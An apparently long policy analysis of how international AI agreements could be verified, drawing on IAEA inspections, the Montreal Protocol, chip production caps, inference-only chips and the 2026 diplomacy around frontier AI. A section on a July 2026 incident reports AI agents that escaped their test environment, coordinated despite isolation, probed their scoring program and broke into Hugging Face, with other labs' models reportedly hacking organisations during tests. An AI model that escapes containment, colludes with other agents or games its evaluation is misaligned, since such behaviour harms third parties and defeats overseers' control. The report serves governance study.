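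The IAEA's other kind of sampling, taking small amounts of material to a laboratory, has a closer counterpart for AI chips. Shavit has proposed that chips save copies of a model's weights at intervals during training and record a hash of each copy, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. Inspectors would then examine the records of randomly selected chips. If 10,000 of a million chips had worked on an undeclared run, checking 300 at random would give a 95 per cent chance of selecting at least one of them. This assumes that the records are genuine and that the chips are on the list inspectors sample from.

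Inspectors could also repeat part of the training. They would load one saved copy of the model, train it on the data that the developer said came next, and check whether the result matched the next saved copy. Repeating 1 per cent of a run of 10²⁶ operations would occupy 1,000 of the example's chips for about 29 days. Developers would not want to hand over their weights, so Shavit suggests doing this on neutral computers that both sides trust. A secure and efficient version of the method does not yet exist.

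### Combining the evidence

The IAEA compares what a state reports, what inspectors find and what other sources show. Krawec thinks the agency's system works because of this comparison, and she recommends the same combination for AI. If a company declared 20,000 chips but its site used enough electricity for 60,000, inspectors would have reason to ask about the difference even if every document looked correct.

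Krawec would start with public sources. IAEA software collects news, scientific papers, company announcements and photographs relevant to nuclear activity twice a day. It labels them by country and plant, and analysts check the results. A similar database for AI could track model releases, patents and shipments of computing hardware. Krawec rates this idea highly because independent researchers could set it up without permission from any government or company. The database would miss whatever a country or company kept out of public view, so it would mainly help inspectors decide where to look.

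In a 2023 study of nuclear arms control, Baker reached a similar conclusion about overlapping evidence and recommended building an incomplete verification system early, with the legal authority to close gaps quickly if governments later wanted more verification. In 2025 Baker and four colleagues described six largely independent layers of verification. One uses security features inside chips, two use separate monitoring devices, and three depend on people, including whistleblowers. Most of the technology was still unbuilt or untested, but with several layers an agreement would not depend on any single device.

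### Is the nuclear comparison a mistake?

In the AI Frontiers article *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, Horowitz and Kahn (2025) argue that these resemblances are too shallow to support a nuclear-style system. AI has uses throughout the economy, whereas the bomb is by far the most important use of nuclear technology in world politics. AI also doesn't depend on anything as easy to withhold as plutonium. Very few companies make advanced chips, but smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers to China, and Chinese firms may eventually make their own. Slightly older chips and freely available models may also be good enough for most purposes.

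These objections are strong against a plan to keep AI out of certain countries, but weaker against an agreement between two governments that already have the chips and want to check on each other. Horowitz and Kahn's last point may even be a reason to expect easier verification. They say a country either has nuclear weapons or does not, while the value of AI rises gradually with its quality. A single hidden bomb matters enormously, so nuclear inspectors have to look for small quantities of nuclear material. If a somewhat better model brings only a modest advantage, AI inspectors could tolerate larger errors. They could not if superintelligence gave its creator a lasting lead, which Horowitz and Kahn do not rule out.

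A 2026 essay in *Foreign Affairs* adds that the comparison overstates the nuclear regime's success (Minval Politika published the essay in Russian, and Digi24 summarised it in Romanian in *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*). American pressure ended Taiwan's and South Korea's weapons programmes, Sweden and Switzerland gave up theirs because of the cost, and the most determined countries built the bomb anyway. This history is a good reason not to expect too much from inspectors, but it is little evidence of whether their methods would work on chips.

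The essay also objects that profit-driven private companies are developing AI faster than governments can regulate it. Private ownership is familiar to IAEA inspectors, who have long worked in commercial plants whose owners had trade secrets to protect. Governments can likewise require AI companies to keep records and admit inspectors. The speed of development is harder to deal with, because companies may have stopped using the equipment a rule describes by the time it is negotiated.

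Once copies of a model's weights have spread, even a perfect inventory of chips will not recover them. War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset* quotes two experts who say that nuclear weapons have no equivalent to the public release of a powerful AI model. In Daley's words, a system provides "information, not a warning" if it detects a forbidden training run only after someone has copied the model.

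Better algorithms would weaken any limit based on computation. Suppose the computation needed to train a model of a given ability halves each year. After two years, a model that once took 10²⁶ operations would take a quarter as many, and the 10,000 missing chips could train it in 72 days instead of 289. Governments could lower the threshold, but they would then have to monitor many more companies. Developers can also make an existing model more capable by letting it compute for longer when it answers a question, which a limit on training does not cover.

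Defenders of verification accept many of these points. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* deliberately made pessimistic assumptions and still found that governments could verify many agreements without speculative technology. Existing hardware would be enough for some of them, and with serious effort governments could verify rules for data centres within a few years. That is sooner than the dates for on-chip metering, because inspectors with other equipment would not have to wait for new chips. In the podcast *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) think governments have more urgent work to do regulating AI at home before they try to build international systems.

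Another AI Frontiers article, *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, argues that the United States and China could give auditors comprehensive access to their major AI companies instead of waiting for technology that makes cheating impossible. That would solve much of the technical problem, but each government would have to let the other learn a great deal about its most valuable industry.

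### Better monitoring and better spying

Daley thinks this exposure is the central difficulty. He imagines an agreement that requires China and the United States to declare large training runs in advance and allow monitoring of them. To check a declaration, a monitor might want to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what they are running. Those facts would also reveal how quickly the country could assemble computing power in a crisis, where its supply was weak and which sites worked for the military. Since Iran's experience, governments may also worry that a list of important sites could help an attacker choose targets.

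Fixed missile silos are simpler to inspect than biological fermenters, because they are easy to recognise and have little other use. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a weapon, so an inspector looking for a weapon may learn valuable secrets about a vaccine. Daley places data centres between the two. They are large and visible, but the same machines can run permitted research, commercial products and forbidden work.

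Better technology does not necessarily stop monitoring from revealing secrets. Even if a laboratory sent monitors only regular statements that its chips were used within the rules, the timing of those statements might reveal how often it runs experiments. Combined with satellite pictures, job advertisements and electricity use, that timing might show when a new model was due. A government also has to consider what a rival could learn from the same data years later with more capable AI.

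Daley expects this to produce a vicious circle. Fear of spying leads a government to restrict access, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which revive the fear of spying. The test-ban negotiators had a similar problem with on-site inspections, but improvements to their seismometers did not make industrial espionage easier.

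Daley proposes a partial remedy he calls filterability. A monitoring system would separate the evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected country would be able to confirm what the system collected, kept and passed on. The rule that limits IAEA inspectors to strategic points serves much the same purpose. Daley cites experiments that reduced the leakage of unneeded information in six narrow tasks, but nobody knows whether this would work against a determined state. He also wants experts from both sides to test possible systems before governments settle their positions.

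Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* similarly proposes that governments agree on a short list of claims to check and keep model weights, customer data and unrelated details of the data centre private. Dong, in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by a research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, says modern cryptography can already prove that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. Proving a single fact this way is much easier than proving that thousands of chips followed the rules for three months. Shavit considered such proofs too inefficient for large training runs, so he proposed the neutral computers.

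*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 24 November 2026), a joint paper by Chinese and Western researchers, discusses how to turn broad goals for AI into specific claims that someone can check. It names three complementary approaches, which are oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. The tools described above fit these categories fairly naturally. Audits and inspections are forms of oversight, cryptographic records offer proof, and monitoring chips or power supplies relies on infrastructure.

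Shih and colleagues acknowledge that some of the mechanisms are more mature than others and that officials and companies would have to help identify arrangements both countries could accept. They also consider how to conduct research on verification that both sides would trust. Neither government is likely to rely on a monitoring device that the other designed alone, even if its own engineers find no flaws in it.

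## Which Montreal Protocol methods would work for AI chips?

The Montreal Protocol controlled CFCs at a few factories and ports. That approach suits AI chips in one respect, because even fewer companies make them. But refrigerator makers could switch to other ways of keeping food cold, and AI developers have no comparable alternative to large training runs for producing a more capable model.

### A few factories

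DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, whereas TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips, according to the United Nations brief on verification. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a review of ways to enforce AI agreements, finds similar concentration in the rest of the supply chain. TSMC also dominates advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory into a finished unit. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that these units need. ASML is still the only maker of extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, and it depends on a single German company, Zeiss, for their mirrors. Each machine takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes to ship.

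Chip design is somewhat less concentrated, since Google, Amazon and Huawei design their own chips. But Feith, who favours strict export controls, writes that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's. He also cites an estimate that Huawei will probably produce 1 or 2 per cent as much advanced computing capacity as Nvidia.

### Capping production

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) includes production caps among the tools for a worldwide "pause button". Governments could probably enforce a cap because, according to *How to Catch a GPU*, a factory for frontier chips is too large and complex to build in secret. A cap would also take effect quickly. CNAS (2026), a Washington research institute, finds that chip manufacturing is already becoming the main limit on the growth of AI compute. However, TSMC makes most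 of its chips in Taiwan, which China claims and few governments recognise as a state, so negotiators would need a way to bind the factories there to the cap.

A cap limits new chips but leaves the existing ones running. If production is steady, the total eventually settles at yearly production multiplied by average lifetime, as the amount of CFCs in the air would have. Suppose the world has 10 million advanced chips, makes 5 million a year, and each lasts five years. With production frozen at that rate, the total would grow to 25 million. A 50 per cent cut, like the one agreed at Montreal, would still let it reach 12.5 million. To keep it at 10 million, governments would have to cut production by 60 per cent.

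This growth matters if governments pause training while factories keep making chips. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a government that secretly resumes work during a pause and tries to catch up with the leader. Catching up takes 12 months if the government resumes at the start of the pause, but less than six if it resumes two years later, because by then it has far more chips.

### Adding up different chips

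American export rules already weight chips by performance, much as the Protocol weights chemicals by the ozone they destroy. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) notes that the rules limit "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores 16,000, as does one that performs 2,000 trillion on 8-bit numbers.

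In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose limiting companies using a weighted total of their chip use. Each company would record the hours it uses on every type of chip, combine them into this total and publish the share of it spent on making models more capable. In their example, this share falls from 66 per cent to 20 per cent. They think auditors could keep the error to about 6 per cent even if companies tried to cheat.

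Any single score is a rougher measure for chips than for chemicals. A kilogram of CFC-11 does the same damage whoever releases it, but a chip's value for training depends on its memory and its links to other chips. Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* explains that during training every chip must share its results with all the others before the next step can begin. Ten thousand badly connected chips may therefore be much less useful for training than their combined score implies. Al Ramiah and colleagues accept this but would still count operations, because a simple rule is easier to apply consistently.

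People can also rent chips in a foreign country over the internet, so a country's imports don't reveal how much compute its companies use. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes checks that the United States could introduce in about a year to find out where exported chips are, who buys or rents them, and whether anyone uses them for prohibited purposes. The Protocol's import and export licences cover only part of this.

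### Outsiders and poorer countries

The Protocol restricted trade with countries that did not join. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a similar restriction on advanced chips, which a state could import only if an international agency had certified its AI regulation. The Biden administration issued a related rule that capped chip exports to most countries but let data centre operators exceed the caps if they met strict security and reporting standards (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025.

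Schwab, who leads a research team on AI governance, also thinks that an AI treaty should leave countries worse off if they opt out. But a trade ban threatens only countries that need foreign chips and can still get them. The United States has restricted chip sales to China since 2022, so China would lose less than most countries by staying out, and a stricter ban would give it more reason to build its own chip industry. Frank Biermann, a scholar of global governance interviewed by GESDA, says it is still unclear whether the Montreal Protocol's trade limits or its funding for developing countries had more effect.

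Longer deadlines would be risky for chips. If poorer countries could keep buying training chips for another ten years, American and Chinese companies could build their data centres there. Financial help would be safer, but the amount would be hard to calculate. The Multilateral Fund can find out what new equipment costs a refrigerator factory, but no one can reliably price the growth or medical advances a country expects from models that don't exist yet. A commenter on *Is pausing AI possible?*, a 2024 forum post, argues that a pause hurts the countries that expect to gain most from AI, many of them in the global South. Cheap access to existing models would compensate them only partly.

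### Panels and tighter limits

Expert panels would be easier to adapt. Al Ramiah and colleagues recommend one that would lower compute thresholds as training becomes more efficient. For example, if a new model matched an older one's test results with half the computation, the panel could halve the threshold. The EU already lets the European Commission revise its threshold without the full Parliament's approval, much as the Protocol's parties can tighten controls without a new treaty.

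The panel would also have to consider the computing a model does when it answers a question. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that with enough of this computing, an ability that normally takes 10²⁶ operations of training might take only 10²⁴. Engineers at AI companies know most about such methods, and the experience of the ozone panels suggests they would help the panel more willingly once their employers had to comply anyway.

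The Protocol began with a modest cut and became stricter. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* also recommends stages, but its first stage is drastic. The government would temporarily stop companies from improving frontier models, perhaps by making them use all their compute to serve customers. This comes first because it is simple to enforce. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) describes later options, including a limit on each company's contribution to existential risk, set at 1 per cent a month in one example. Outside assessors would enforce the limit, but they would have to estimate a risk that experts dispute. IFP, an American think tank, would instead set thresholds in advance and slow the automation of AI research only if companies crossed them.

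### The hardwired pause

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed using the concentrated supply chain to stop frontier training altogether. Three of them, Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, summarised the plan in a newspaper article, *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, which Mint published in English. Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and make "inference-only" chips instead. (Inference means running a finished model, for instance to answer a question.)

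To train a model, a chip has to calculate each correction to the weights and store the new values. In Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, Holliday said an inference-only chip would restrict operations needed for training. Designers could also make the chip run only models that had passed safety standards. In the strictest version, the manufacturer builds one model's weights permanently into the circuits.

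AI Central's *Hardwired* describes the HC1, a chip made by the Toronto company Taalas with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B model etched into it. Taalas claims that it produces about 17,000 tokens a second for each user, but at the time nobody had published an independent test. The HC1 uses neither high-bandwidth memory nor advanced packaging, so governments might be able to restrict both without stopping chips like it. But its model has only 8 billion parameters, and one with 400 billion would need about 50 chips at the same density. The HC1 also has some rewritable memory for small additions that adjust the model, so officials would have to consider how much an owner could change the model's behavior.

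Old chips would remain a danger for years. Under the plan, governments would register them, check that nobody was using them for training and retire them as inference-only chips became available. Governments would also control lithography machines and rare earths. Scientists could still use training-capable chips for declared research at internationally governed sites. Without an arrangement like this, rivals who distrusted each other's monitoring might have to switch off their chips, and *The Closing Window* (2026) notes that they would lose the economic benefits of existing models too.

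The plan assumes that the United States and China both want a pause as long as each can verify that the other is keeping to it. Mint's version also requires governments to have a fairly complete census of existing chips, monitor chip factories strictly, and stop the developers of approved models from exploiting their monopoly.

### Could it last ten years?

The researchers say the pause could last "a decade or more", depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient. Fithian estimates that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's current flagship, took more than 100,000 chips and four to six months to train. A significantly better model would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and a government would struggle to hide a project that large.

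As training methods improve, training would need less computing power and become easier to hide. *Is a pause enforceable?* estimates that detection would probably fail below the computing power of about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and that active concealment might raise this threshold. Suppose training a significantly better model would take the equivalent of 300,000 H100s today. After five halvings, it would take about 9,400, which is below the threshold. The pause would therefore be enforceable for about five years if the requirement halved every year, or about ten if it halved every two years.

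A decade is therefore possible, but only if training methods improve slowly. The pause might itself slow that improvement, since researchers test new methods by training models. But small experiments would remain possible, and Mint's article concedes that training on a single computer may be undetectable.

### Who would gain and who would lose?

DuPont came to support limits on CFCs partly because it expected to profit from substitutes. Nvidia is less well placed to do so. It does sell chips designed for inference, including the Groq 3 LPX, but Stratechery attributes its dominance in training to its supply of high-bandwidth memory and its technology for connecting chips. A switch to hardwired chips like the HC1 would make both less valuable, and Nvidia would be giving up its strongest market for one in which a start-up might beat it.

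Makers of hardwired chips would clearly gain. New models now quickly make their chips obsolete, but during a pause the chips could stay useful for years. Companies with approved models would also save the cost of training new ones and face less competition. Their investors might still object. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic alone entered compute agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, many of them lasting years. The 1985 output of the three main CFCs was worth $1.2 billion to $1.6 billion at the prices of the time. Even after adjusting for inflation, Anthropic's reported commitments are roughly a hundred times as large.

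China would have to accept a pause while it was behind. After American AI executives called for a slowdown in September 2026, Chinese state newspapers accused them of seeking a monopoly, according to the Israeli news site ynet. But China might also benefit, because a ban on training chips would make Nvidia's lead over Huawei less important, and Feith expects that lead to grow to as much as 17 times by 2027. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models. If so, an American pause would slow China too, though this also gives China a reason to wait for the United States to act alone.

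### Where AI differs from CFCs

Governments could give up CFCs without weakening their armed forces. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) argues that a great power will need its own cutting-edge AI for economic and military reasons. A government that believes this will worry more about a rival's small violation of an AI agreement than it would have about a few thousand tonnes of illegal CFC-11.

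An agreement on AI chips would also be less likely to detect a violation. Chemists could detect extra CFC-11 from Hawaii, without permission from the country that released it. AI training leaves no comparable trace in the air, so monitors would need access to data centres, or intelligence good enough to find hidden ones.

The danger of AI is also more disputed than that of CFCs was. By the time governments tightened the Protocol in 1990, scientists had established that CFCs were destroying ozone. AI experts still disagree about whether progress will accelerate towards superintelligence or level off, and Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* shows how that disagreement affects views on chip controls. Someone who expects AI to level off has little reason to accept a pause.

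*The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, argues that a pause cannot work if nobody can verify what frontier models can do. This objection is weaker against a limit on chip production, because inspectors can count chips without judging a model's abilities. They would still have to judge those abilities to decide which models to approve.

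### Were substitutes missing in 1987 too?

Supporters of limiting chips can point out that governments agreed to cut CFCs before several of the main replacements were on sale. GESDA's description of substitutes as "close at hand" is fair only if it means that chemists knew of promising compounds. The treaty gave companies a reason to start producing them.

Taalas has already built an inference-only chip, and a firm date for ending the production of training chips would encourage others to invest in them. This is a good reply to the complaint that such chips are not ready. On readiness alone, they have a better start than some CFC substitutes had in 1987.

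Inference-only chips are a much weaker substitute for anyone who wants more capable models, because they can only keep existing models running. A water-based cleaner, by contrast, could do the same job as CFC-113. The Montreal Protocol also became easier to keep as engineers found cheaper ways to do without CFCs, whereas a pause would become harder to keep if engineers found a way to train frontier models on fewer chips, or to get much better answers out of approved ones.

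## How far has AI governance moved from alarm to mandate to design?

In September 2026, twenty countries called for control of frontier models. The United States and China agreed that autumn to talk about AI risks, and nine governments signed a declaration on advanced AI in Paris in November. These commitments are voluntary, and neither the September call nor the Paris declaration includes a request to design a way of checking how AI chips are used. The United States tightened its binding rules on chips that November, but it did so to hold China back.

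### The July incident and the warnings that followed

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data. (An agent is a model that carries out a series of actions on a computer by itself.) METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part in the attack. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the program scoring their test worked.

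Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also hacked other organisations during tests, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, warned that AI could kill the human race by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, a safety executive at Anthropic, put the chance of this at more than 10 per cent. Within days the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for slower development.

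An employees' letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI. In effect, it asks for the design stage to begin without waiting for a treaty.

The public was already uneasy about AI a year before the Hugging Face attack. In June 2025 the Pew Research Center asked Americans whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence in daily life" made them feel more excited or more concerned. Half said more concerned, 10 per cent said more excited, and most of the rest said both equally. The question was about daily life, so the answers are weak evidence about public support for limits on frontier training. They also predate the attack, so they can't show whether it changed anyone's mind.

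### The call led by Finland and Norway

On 21 September Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, and Jonas Gahr Støre, the prime minister of Norway, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) at the UN General Assembly in New York. The text refers to AI systems "circumventing testing safeguards" and breaking into real systems. This is direct evidence that the summer's incidents influenced the leaders who signed it. The text also cites warnings from leading scientists and executives, but not public opinion.

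The call makes three requests. Companies should accept mandatory testing and independent evaluation before releasing a model. Governments should coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. UN members should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross certain capability thresholds.

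News reports differ on how many countries signed. Romania's DCNews counted 22 states in *22 de state susțin apelul*, while Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 and the European Commission in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. The published list has 22 names, but two are Finnish and one is the president of the Commission, so it represents 20 countries. They include Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. The United States, China, Britain, France and India were not on the list at launch.

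The call is not binding. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that it creates no agency and does not define the thresholds. In Eriksen (2026), *Hard kritikk mot Støres KI-opprop*, the Norwegian professor Morten Goodwin says it has no real power. It also does not ask anyone to slow down.

Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights group in Berlin, objects in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on. He wants the European Union and the United States to enforce the laws they already have, including those against hacking, and to threaten executives with prison and companies with fines in the billions. His argument fits the summer's incidents, since breaking into someone else's computers is already illegal in most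 countries. But prosecutors would have to show who was responsible for an attack that no person ordered, and criminal law usually takes effect only after the damage is done.

### Washington and Beijing

Three days after the launch, Xi Jinping began talks with President Trump in Washington. They agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety, and the White House said they would call the technology "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Analysts in The News International's *Was AI the real breakthrough at Xi-Trump summit?* (2026) thought the channel might matter more than the summit's trade agreements. The channel would let one government warn the other about an incident, but it doesn't limit what either may build or let either check on the other.

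On 29 September Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary, but its signatories include Google, Meta and Nvidia, none of which signed the Paris declaration six weeks later.

The American government had already rejected centralised control of AI at the United Nations, and Trump repeated the point at a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November. He said the technology had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, but that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and would not allow it, as quoted in The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

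Trump met Xi the same day for about an hour. The best account of what they decided about AI comes from Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary. He said on television after returning home that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

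Bessent spoke first of "any military decisions" and then of "major military actions". Navies have long had guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles, because a sailor may not react in time. Using such a gun would break the first version of the promise but probably not the second. Either version would also be hard to verify, since an inspector who found an officer at a console would not know whether the officer made decisions or approved whatever the machine suggested.

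China's account was more general. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the state news agency Xinhua as saying Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. Xinhua describes a proposal by one side, but BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) says the leaders agreed to establish minimum guardrails for AI safety. That claim goes further than either Bessent's or Xinhua's account and needs better evidence.

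The agreement is somewhat broader than the one Xi reached with President Biden in November 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But it concerns armies' use of AI, whereas the Finnish and Norwegian call is about companies that might lose control of the technology. Bessent described nothing in the agreement that would limit a training run.

### The Paris declaration

France had not signed the September call, but two days after the call it arranged a UN Security Council meeting on AI. On 9 November President Macron held his own meeting, partly by video, which produced the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The Dutch government's copy lists nine countries, including Britain, Japan and Canada, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counted six countries and ten companies.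 Bessent took part, but the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta.

The declaration is more specific than the September call about what companies should do. Developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to have a way of shutting down models within their control, including during training and internal use. Covering training and internal use made sense after the summer, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing. Signatories also agree to publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format, and policymakers promise confidential channels for whistleblowers.

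Some of the promises leave companies considerable freedom. A developer will support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with its existing practices, so a company could argue that it already complies. The signatories also commit to sharing information, reporting incidents and setting up early warning systems, but the text does not specify what a company must report or how soon. It recognises the value of strengthening existing reporting arrangements and exploring whether a new cooperation mechanism would help. The French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacked teeth, and Stanciuc notes that it sets no shared limits on risk.

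The table separates what these acts ask for from what anyone can enforce.

| Act, 2026 | Who agreed | What it does | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call for Control, 21 September | 20 countries and the Commission's president | Asks for testing, shared standards and a possible UN institution | None |
| US–China channel, September | The two governments | Lets them communicate about AI risks | Political promise |
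| White House accord, 29 September | Trump and six companies | Internal controls and outside auditors | None |
| Paris declaration, 9 November | Nine countries and nine companies | Disclosure, evaluation, shutdown mechanisms | None |
| American chip restrictions, 16 November | The United States alone | Limits China's access to advanced chips, including rented ones abroad | Binding on those under American jurisdiction |
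| Shenzhen, 19 November | Trump and Xi, according to Bessent | Human involvement in military decisions | Political promise |

The EU's AI Act is also binding, but only on developers who sell in Europe.

### What kind of agency?

Stubb told Politico that he would personally prefer a body like the IAEA within the UN system, according to the Korean broadcaster SBS. He added, probably with Trump in mind, that governments should keep their options open so that nobody rejects the idea merely because the UN is involved. Støre hoped the G7 and G20 would take up the subject because they are smaller and more focused.

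Britain also prefers the G20, whose presidency it will hold in 2027. It did not sign the September call, and ChannelNews' *Plus de 20 pays signent une déclaration appelant à une régulation mondiale* (2026) reports that its prime minister wants to work out safety standards at the G20 instead. The G20 includes both the United States and China, but it has no inspectors or permanent staff, so it could agree on standards more easily than it could check compliance with them.

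A body on the IAEA model would send its own inspectors into data centres or laboratories. Other proposals follow civil aviation, where national authorities do most of the inspecting. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, sets safety standards and audits how well each government enforces them, and a country can restrict flights by airlines from a state whose regulator falls short. Belfield's plan to sell advanced chips only to countries with certified AI regulation would apply a similar penalty. The aviation model needs fewer international inspectors and exposes fewer secrets to foreigners. But it depends on trusting governments to police their own companies, which is much easier with airlines than with a technology that the United States and China both consider vital to their security.

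Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested a more gradual approach to the Security Council on 23 September. He would begin with narrow agreements that every member could support, such as a ban on using AI to design biological weapons. He also called for evaluation and verification systems that keep up with the technology, so that states can check each other's commitments. Another system would notify governments of serious incidents. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a civil-society appeal, asks for more at once. It calls on governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do, and to make those limits enforceable.

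American objections concern security as well as dislike of the UN. Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Someone who believes this will see any limit that applies equally to both countries as a loss of security.

China talks more warmly about international rules but wants different ones. In 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and in July 2026 Xi told a conference in Shanghai that AI should be a "symphony of international cooperation". He warned that unequal access could create new injustices, and he has offered developing countries open-source models and help building their own capabilities. An agency that restricted chips or powerful open models would conflict with that offer. Japan signed the Paris declaration, but its prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said states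 might monitor models in different ways, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

### Has anyone commissioned a design?

A government commissions a design when it gives specific people a question and a deadline. Byrnes did this in January 1946, as did the governments that sent experts to Geneva in 1958. The September call asks UN members to "explore" an institution that could enable verification. It names no one to do the work, provides no money and sets no date.

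The Paris declaration comes closer, committing its signatories to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with shared technical standards and tools. It gives a role to an existing network of government institutes that test AI, and Britain and Japan offered their institutes' expertise. This technical work has government backing, but it concerns what a model can do, and the declaration does not mention chips or data centres. An evaluator could find that a model can help someone make a weapon and still not know how many chips trained it or whether another model is being trained elsewhere.

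The September call also emphasizes capability, since it would bring states together when models cross certain thresholds. Inspectors who count chips could only estimate when a model might cross one. An agency enforcing such thresholds would therefore need both to count chips and to test models, and governments have so far focused more on testing.

The clearest government demand for checks on AI chips comes from American export policy. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that agencies explore ways to confirm where advanced chips are. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress that May, went further. As introduced, it would have the Commerce Department require location checks on exported advanced chips within 180 days of becoming law, and study additional security features. This would be a mandate, but for enforcing one country's rules rather than a treaty.

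The November 2026 restrictions increase the need for such tools. Because the restrictions cover overseas data centres where Chinese customers can rent computing power, officials have to find out who is using a chip as well as where it is. A future agreement would need some of the same information.

China may not trust equipment that the United States designed for this purpose. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip contained features that could track or disable it, after American legislators called for tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. Bessent said in November that China had ordered few of the H200 chips it may buy under licence because it was trying to build its own, though he thought it was probably many years behind. If China succeeds, American tracking devices will cover a smaller share of its chips.

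Most of the verification methods described earlier come from universities, research institutes and think tanks. Five days after the Shenzhen meeting, Chinese and Western researchers published their joint paper on verifying frontier AI, but it does not commit any government. Governments can adopt such work later, as they did with the seismic network, though that network's designers had a formal mandate from the disarmament conference.

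### How the timing compares

In the historical cases, mandates came between about five months and thirteen years after the alarm. Leaders signed the September call only about ten weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. In 1946, Acheson's committee took about the same time from its appointment to finish a plan for controlling atomic energy.

The comparison depends heavily on when the alarm began. If it began in 2023, when Altman and his colleagues proposed an international oversight body, AI has gone more than three years without a binding international mandate. That is slightly less than the four years between the Bravo test and the agreement to hold expert talks.

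It also matters which governments act. The declaration of November 1945 came from the United States, then the only country with the bomb, and its wartime partners Britain and Canada. The Soviet Union had agreed to a UN commission by the end of that year. The two leading AI powers did not join the September call, which in this respect is more like Ireland's 1958 proposal to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Ireland had no nuclear weapons, and its proposal took ten years to lead to a treaty. Ireland is also one of the twenty countries behind the September call.

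Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. George Chen, a consultant who attended the business meetings in Shenzhen, said that farm trade was easier to advance than AI and chip controls, and that both governments might want to build trust by starting with something easy (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).
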